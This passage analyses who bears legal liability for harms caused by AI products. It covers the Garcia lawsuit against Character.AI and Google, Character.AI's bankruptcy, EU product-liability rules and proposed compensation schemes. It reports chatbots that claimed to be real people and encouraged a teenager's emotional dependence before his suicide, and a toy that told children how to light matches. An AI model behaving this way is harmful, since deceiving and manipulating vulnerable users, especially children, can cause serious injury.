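Most public records of AI failures contain far less detail. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents from three public databases with filings to the SEC, the American securities regulator, to see whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm involved.

An AI model coded each incident from its database record and the linked news articles. The deployer was the party that used the system "under its authority", and the provider was the party that developed the system and released it under its own name. To find the upstream provider, the coding model identified the component that failed or through which the harm occurred, then looked for its supplier. It had to quote a supporting passage and was not allowed to fill gaps from general knowledge.

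Under these rules, FoloToy would be Kumma's provider, and the upstream provider would be OpenAI or Mistral, depending on whose model produced the reply. PIRG would be the deployer, because the rules count researchers who test a product already on sale as deployers. When a deployer has built the component itself, the coder enters its name again as the upstream provider, so a completed upstream provider entry does not always mean that the coder found an outside supplier.

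The paper does not report how often the coder identified an upstream provider. The closest figure comes from a check on the main results in which Allmendinger and colleagues also counted companies that had supplied only a component. This added 53 incidents, or about 3 per cent, for a total of 1,954. They could not check another 23 links to such suppliers against the necessary filings.

The study covers only companies that file with the SEC, so the 3 per cent is not the share of all incidents with an identifiable supplier. It leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The Kumma and Grok cases would probably fall outside the sample for the same reason.

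Often the records do not identify even the company that provided or deployed the AI system. The three databases together contained 9,001 incidents, of which 3,828 involved malicious use of AI. In 1,706 of those (45 per cent), the records named no provider or deployer.

A database entry can also name the wrong supplier. One of the three databases belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Its AI-generated summary of the Kumma case says that the toy was using OpenAI's GPT-4o when it explained how to light matches (OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025)), but PIRG's report says that the toy was running Mistral Large.

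## Character.AI and Google: when a supplier can be held liable

OpenAI punished FoloToy by cutting off its access, but that would not compensate a child harmed by the toy. A family seeking damages from a company further up the chain has to sue it, and American courts have ruled on few such claims against AI suppliers. One of the first began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

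### What Garcia alleged about Google

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the companies' requests to dismiss the case (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). At that stage, a judge must treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the facts in her order are Garcia's account.

Setzer began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots. His therapist did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after last messaging that chatbot. Garcia blamed the app's design. The app did not confirm users' ages, its chatbots imitated human habits such as stuttering, and many of them insisted they were real people.

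Google did not run the app, but Garcia alleged several links between the two companies.

| Alleged link | Date | Bearing on Google's liability |
|---|---|---|
| The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed the chatbot model LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it on safety grounds | Until November 2021 | Matters if Google's own model or technology went into the app |
| Google supplied cloud computing and specialised chips | From May 2023 | May show that Google helped build the product |
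| Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares | 2023 | Makes Google an investor, not a supplier of parts |
| Google licensed Character Technologies' model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders | August 2024 | Came after Setzer's death, so cannot have caused it |

### The component manufacturer theory

Under Florida law, a company that makes a component of a product can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it was substantially involved in building that component into the product and the combination was defective. For example, a brake maker might be liable if it helped a carmaker fit good brakes to a car that was too heavy for them.

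Google argued that the app contained none of its proprietary technology. Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a component merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She cited a case in which drug companies had not supplied a "component" when a generic manufacturer copied their labels. But Garcia also alleged that Google had first built the app's underlying model and contributed intellectual property to its design, which, if true, meant that Google had supplied a component.

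Conway then found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google had helped integrate the part into the app. Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. She also alleged that the model's human-like manner was a defect because it led Setzer to read too much into its words.

The step about integration is the weakest. Renting a company the chips that run its model is different from helping to build the model into an app, and if the chips were enough, every cloud provider with an AI customer could face the same claim. Conway herself cited a ruling that a seat maker had not substantially participated just by designing its seats together with a carmaker. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a chatbot that began inside Google, left, and partly returned. Few AI suppliers have such a history with a customer, so Conway's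 ruling may not help people who sue suppliers without one.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known, and that it gave substantial help beyond routine business services. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers, which Conway thought made actual knowledge plausible. However, a company can know that its own model is risky without knowing that another company's product is defective.

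Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide*, 2025). Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called it "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying the app's digital infrastructure (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). However, Conway decided only that the claim could proceed.

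### What the order and the settlement left open

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it wasn't. She allowed Garcia to pursue product liability claims over design choices, such as the lack of age checks, but not over ideas or expressions in the conversations. The alleged defect in Google's component is hard to classify as design or expression, because a model's human-like manner consists largely of what it writes. Conway also did not decide whether her court had authority over the two founders. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

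In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that they had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

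OpenAI and Meta face similar allegations, and legal experts had expected the case to show how courts would handle them (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*). Because the case settled, no jury considered whether Google had supplied a component, and no appeal court considered whether Conway had applied the law correctly. Other plaintiffs can cite her order to show that such a claim survived an early challenge, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

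### When the deployer cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Computing costs added to the problems caused by lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites 404 Media figures showing that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. By August, the company was losing $8–9 million a month.

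Character.AI reported assets of $50–100 million (Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). At an auction in December, the investment company Smirks and Pangs won the app and its AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims the company held, for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, and state regulators have objected to the sale, as The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). The hearing that decides whether both deals go through is set for 7–8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

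The two bids would bring in about $45 million in cash. In such a sale, the buyer usually takes the business free of old claims, and other creditors share what remains after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid. Character Technologies listed more than 200 creditors and other parties to notify, and Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the lawsuits would be treated. Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much Google agreed to pay or whether the bankruptcy affected the families who had settled.

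A supplier's liability matters most to a family when the deployer cannot pay all it owes. Suppose a court awards a family $10 million and finds the deployer 70 per cent responsible and its supplier 30 per cent, but the deployer is bankrupt and pays creditors 20 cents for every dollar it owes.

| Rule | Deployer pays | Supplier pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer is liable | $2 million | Nothing | $2 million |
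| Each pays its own share | $1.4 million | $3 million | $4.4 million |
| Each is liable for the whole | $1.4 million | $8.6 million | $10 million |

In the last row, the family collects the full $10 million from the supplier, which then seeks the deployer's $7 million share but recovers only $1.4 million. When a deployer cannot pay its full share, the liability rule determines whether the supplier or the family bears the loss. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage, so Google would not have had to cover Character Technologies' share even if it had lost on every claim.

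### Makers of products and components in EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) uses the rule in the last row. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can include medically recognised harm to psychological health.

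Software counts as a product whether a company sells it on a disc or runs it in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable. The component's maker is liable only if the product's maker built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. Neither maker can use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. Whichever company pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law.

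The Directive defines a component broadly, as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or "related service" that is part of a product or connected to it. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Some contributions to an AI system fit the definition of a component better than others.

| Contribution | Is it a component? |
|---|---|
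| A trained model or a content filter | Yes, as software |
| Live data, such as traffic reports for a navigation system | Yes, as a related service |
| Cloud computing | Arguably, as a related service |
| A training dataset | Unclear, because a component can be intangible but the preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product" |
| Published research | Probably not, because it is information |

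Even if courts accept that a dataset is a component, the injured person would have to show that the dataset made the product defective, which raises the attribution problem again.

If a European court applied the Directive to facts like Garcia's, Google's liability would depend on what it had supplied. A model that too readily encouraged children to become attached to it could be a defective component, but chips that worked as intended could not. The Directive has no equivalent of Florida's rule about suppliers that help integrate a sound part. A component maker also has a defence if the fault lay in the product's overall design or in the product maker's instructions.

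The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product, the company is liable for the defects, rather than the volunteer who wrote the software. A business that releases a model free of charge may still be acting commercially, so publishing the parameters would not necessarily protect it from liability. Bot Mutiny cites a 404 Media report that Character Technologies stopped developing its own foundation models and adapted open-weight ones instead. A European user harmed by a similar app might therefore have a claim against the base model's developer, if the developer had released the model as part of its business and the user could identify the model.

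### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person rarely has access to a developer's records. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. The rule covers only defendants, so a family that sued the deployer alone would need national law to obtain the model developer's test results.

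A court has to presume that a product was defective in any of these circumstances:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. A broader rule applies to complex technology. If proving a defect or a causal link would be excessively difficult for the claimant even after disclosure, the court presumes one or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

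The last rule would help a family that could show a chatbot repeatedly encouraged a child to depend on it but could not identify which part of its training caused this. The family would still have to show that the dependence probably contributed to the harm, which is difficult in a suicide case because suicide usually has several causes.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls updates can also be liable for defects that appear later.

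### Article 25 of the AI Act

A claimant who relies on a breach of safety rules needs to know which company had to follow them. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used to choose job applicants, most of the duties fall on the provider. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another company becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
- substantially modifies such a system, or
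- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A recruitment firm that adapted a general chatbot to rank applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing it used. (The Commission's one-third compute guideline is for determining who becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model.) The chatbot's original provider would then have to supply the information and technical access the firm needed to comply, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

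The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but those that supply general-purpose models are not.

None of this is in force yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 25 probably would not have applied to Character.AI anyway, because companion chatbots are not on the list of high-risk uses. A European family in Garcia's position would have to rely mainly on the Product Liability Directive and national law.

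### The case for making the deployer answer

The deployer decides who will use a system and for what. Character Technologies chose to offer romantic characters in an app that, until August 2024, was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds. A company that supplies a general model or computing power cannot foresee how every customer will use it.

This rule is also simple, because an injured person knows whose app it was and does not have to investigate the supply chain. The deployer can insist on test results and indemnities from its suppliers, buy insurance and raise its prices to cover the risk. Researchers can publish models without fearing a lawsuit over somebody else's app. Blycha and colleagues cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal took a similar approach, rejecting Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

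Under this rule, Character Technologies would be liable for the app and Google would owe nothing. The bankruptcy shows the rule's main weakness, which is that a small company can put millions of people at risk of harm it could never pay for. Lawmakers could require insurance before launch, though insurers might struggle to price it. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers of AI agents could discourage companies from using them unless they have practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

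### The case for making the developer answer

A deployer can add filters and warnings, but it usually cannot examine the training data or retrain the model. The developer can do both, and a single improvement protects users of every product built on the model. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, PNAS, October 2026) gives evidence of how much control developers have. On a child-safety test of emotional grooming and manipulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8 per cent, its later GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent, and GPT-5.4 then fell to 77 per cent. If developers can change the results this much, they can reasonably be expected to answer for them.

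Liability would also give developers a reason to ask customers what they are building, which most providers in PIRG's test did not do.

The objection to holding a model's developer liable is that a safe model can become dangerous in a badly designed product. A developer that had to pay for every customer's mistakes might refuse to serve small companies or stop releasing open models. Supporters of liability can reply that the developer should be liable only for defects in the model itself, but a swap test may show that the harm depended on both the model and the product.

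Garcia's case is a poor test of the disagreement because Character Technologies both developed and deployed its model, so it is liable under either rule. Google would be liable under the developer rule only if Garcia could prove that Google had built the underlying model. After Character Technologies switched to other developers' open-weight models, the two rules would have led to different results.

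### The case for joint liability

Under joint liability, every company that is legally responsible for the harm owes the injured person the full amount, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves. One argument for this rule is that the companies have the contracts, training records and test results, while the family has at best a record of the conversation. It therefore makes sense for the companies to argue about their shares after the family has been paid.

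This rule also suits harm that would not have happened without both companies, because the family can collect damages before anyone decides how to divide responsibility. If one company is bankrupt, the loss falls on another that helped cause the harm.

Under this rule, a supplier found 5 per cent responsible might pay the entire award because it was the only defendant with money. Plaintiffs would have a reason to sue the richest company with any connection to the product, and suppliers would pass the cost on to careful customers as well as careless ones.

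The Directive limits this danger, because a component maker is liable only if its own component was defective. With that condition, joint liability is the most convincing of the three rules for compensating victims. Under this rule, Google would have been liable for the whole award in Garcia's case if it had supplied a defective model, but not if it had only rented out working chips.

### Hilbert's layers of human intent

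Hilbert argues that courts do not need new legal categories for AI, because people make deliberate choices at every stage. He would trace those choices and hold each party responsible according to how specific its intent was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert has given expert testimony in AI litigation, and he thanks Bergman, Garcia's lawyer, in the article. The table applies his five layers to Garcia's allegations.

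| Layer | Human choice | Who made it in Garcia's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system learns to maximise | Character Technologies, possibly with its investors |
| 1. Training | Which data and feedback shape the model | Character Technologies, and Google if the model began there |
| 2. Deployment | Audience, instructions and safeguards | Character Technologies |
| 3. Use | What the user writes | Setzer, though a court would expect little of a child |
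| 4. Duty of care | Watching for harm and responding | Character Technologies |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice belonged to that party, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and what share the party should bear. A party can bear a share without having wanted the specific outcome. Character Technologies did not train its chatbots to encourage suicide, but according to Garcia, it designed them for intimacy and let children use them.

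The scheme works well for the deployer but less well for Google. It has no layer for a company that supplies computing power, which was Google's most clearly documented role while Setzer used the app. It does include investors, but lending money to a start-up is weak evidence that the lender chose what the start-up's chatbots learned. Hilbert writes that Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed foundational technology while knowing the risks. That reasoning depends more on what Google knew and supplied, which ordinary liability law already considers, than on what it intended.

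Hilbert would set each party's percentage share by how far its intent shaped the output, but investigators cannot measure a company's intent. His scheme is more useful as a checklist of the decisions a court should examine. It would also be hard to apply to a trait that spread through subliminal learning, since nobody would have chosen the trait and few could have foreseen it.

Hilbert acknowledges four gaps. EU law already addresses some of them.

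| Gap | Hilbert's remedy | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing liability among many contributors | Superfund rules or a pooled fund | Joint liability, with shares left to national law |
| Proving fault inside an opaque model | Presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise | Similar presumptions in certain circumstances |
| Harm that emerges after release | Clearer duties to monitor and respond | Liability continues while the manufacturer controls the product |
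| Courts that take years | A specialised agency that could require approval before release | No direct remedy |

### Superfund and vaccine models

For the gap about many contributors, Hilbert describes the same four-company chain as in the medicines example and suggests borrowing from American superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land. He summarises the law as making each party liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. The law is stricter in practice, because a party can owe the whole cost when the pollution is hard to divide, unless it proves a reasonable basis for charging it less.

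*Burlington Northern*, the 2009 Supreme Court judgment that Hilbert cites, shows how a court can find such a basis. Two railways had leased part of a polluted site. The trial judge multiplied their share of the land (19 per cent), the share of the time (45 per cent) and the proportion of the chemicals involved (two-thirds) to get about 6 per cent. He raised this to 9 per cent to allow for error, and the Supreme Court accepted the figure.

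AI companies have no obvious equivalent of land area, since neither the amount of data nor the computing power measures a company's effect on a model's behaviour. Reversing the burden of proof would still give suppliers a strong reason to keep records. The judgment is less helpful for holding a company like Google liable. The court cleared Shell, which had sold the chemicals and knew that some leaked during delivery, because it had not intended to dispose of them. An AI version of the law would have to define which suppliers it covered.

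Hilbert's other compensation models pay victims from a common pool. A tax on every dose finances the American vaccine fund, whose rules presume that the vaccine caused certain injuries. About 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding on causation. Nuclear operators must also contribute to pooled insurance. Hilbert intends such funds to supplement lawsuits.

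A small levy on the largest products would easily raise the money. Hilbert's figures imply about 20 billion ChatGPT messages a week, so a hundredth of a cent per message would raise about $104 million a year. Deciding whom to pay would be harder. Vaccine officials can list particular injuries and when each should appear, but chatbot conversations vary far more than vaccine doses. A flat levy would also charge a careful homework app as much per message as a reckless companion app, unless the rate depended on safety tests or past claims.

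The fund would pay a family in Garcia's position even if Character Technologies went out of business, and the family would not have to prove Google's part in the app. But if the fund settled most claims without deciding what caused the harm, as the vaccine fund does, the public might learn no more about a supplier's role than it did from the private settlement in January 2026.
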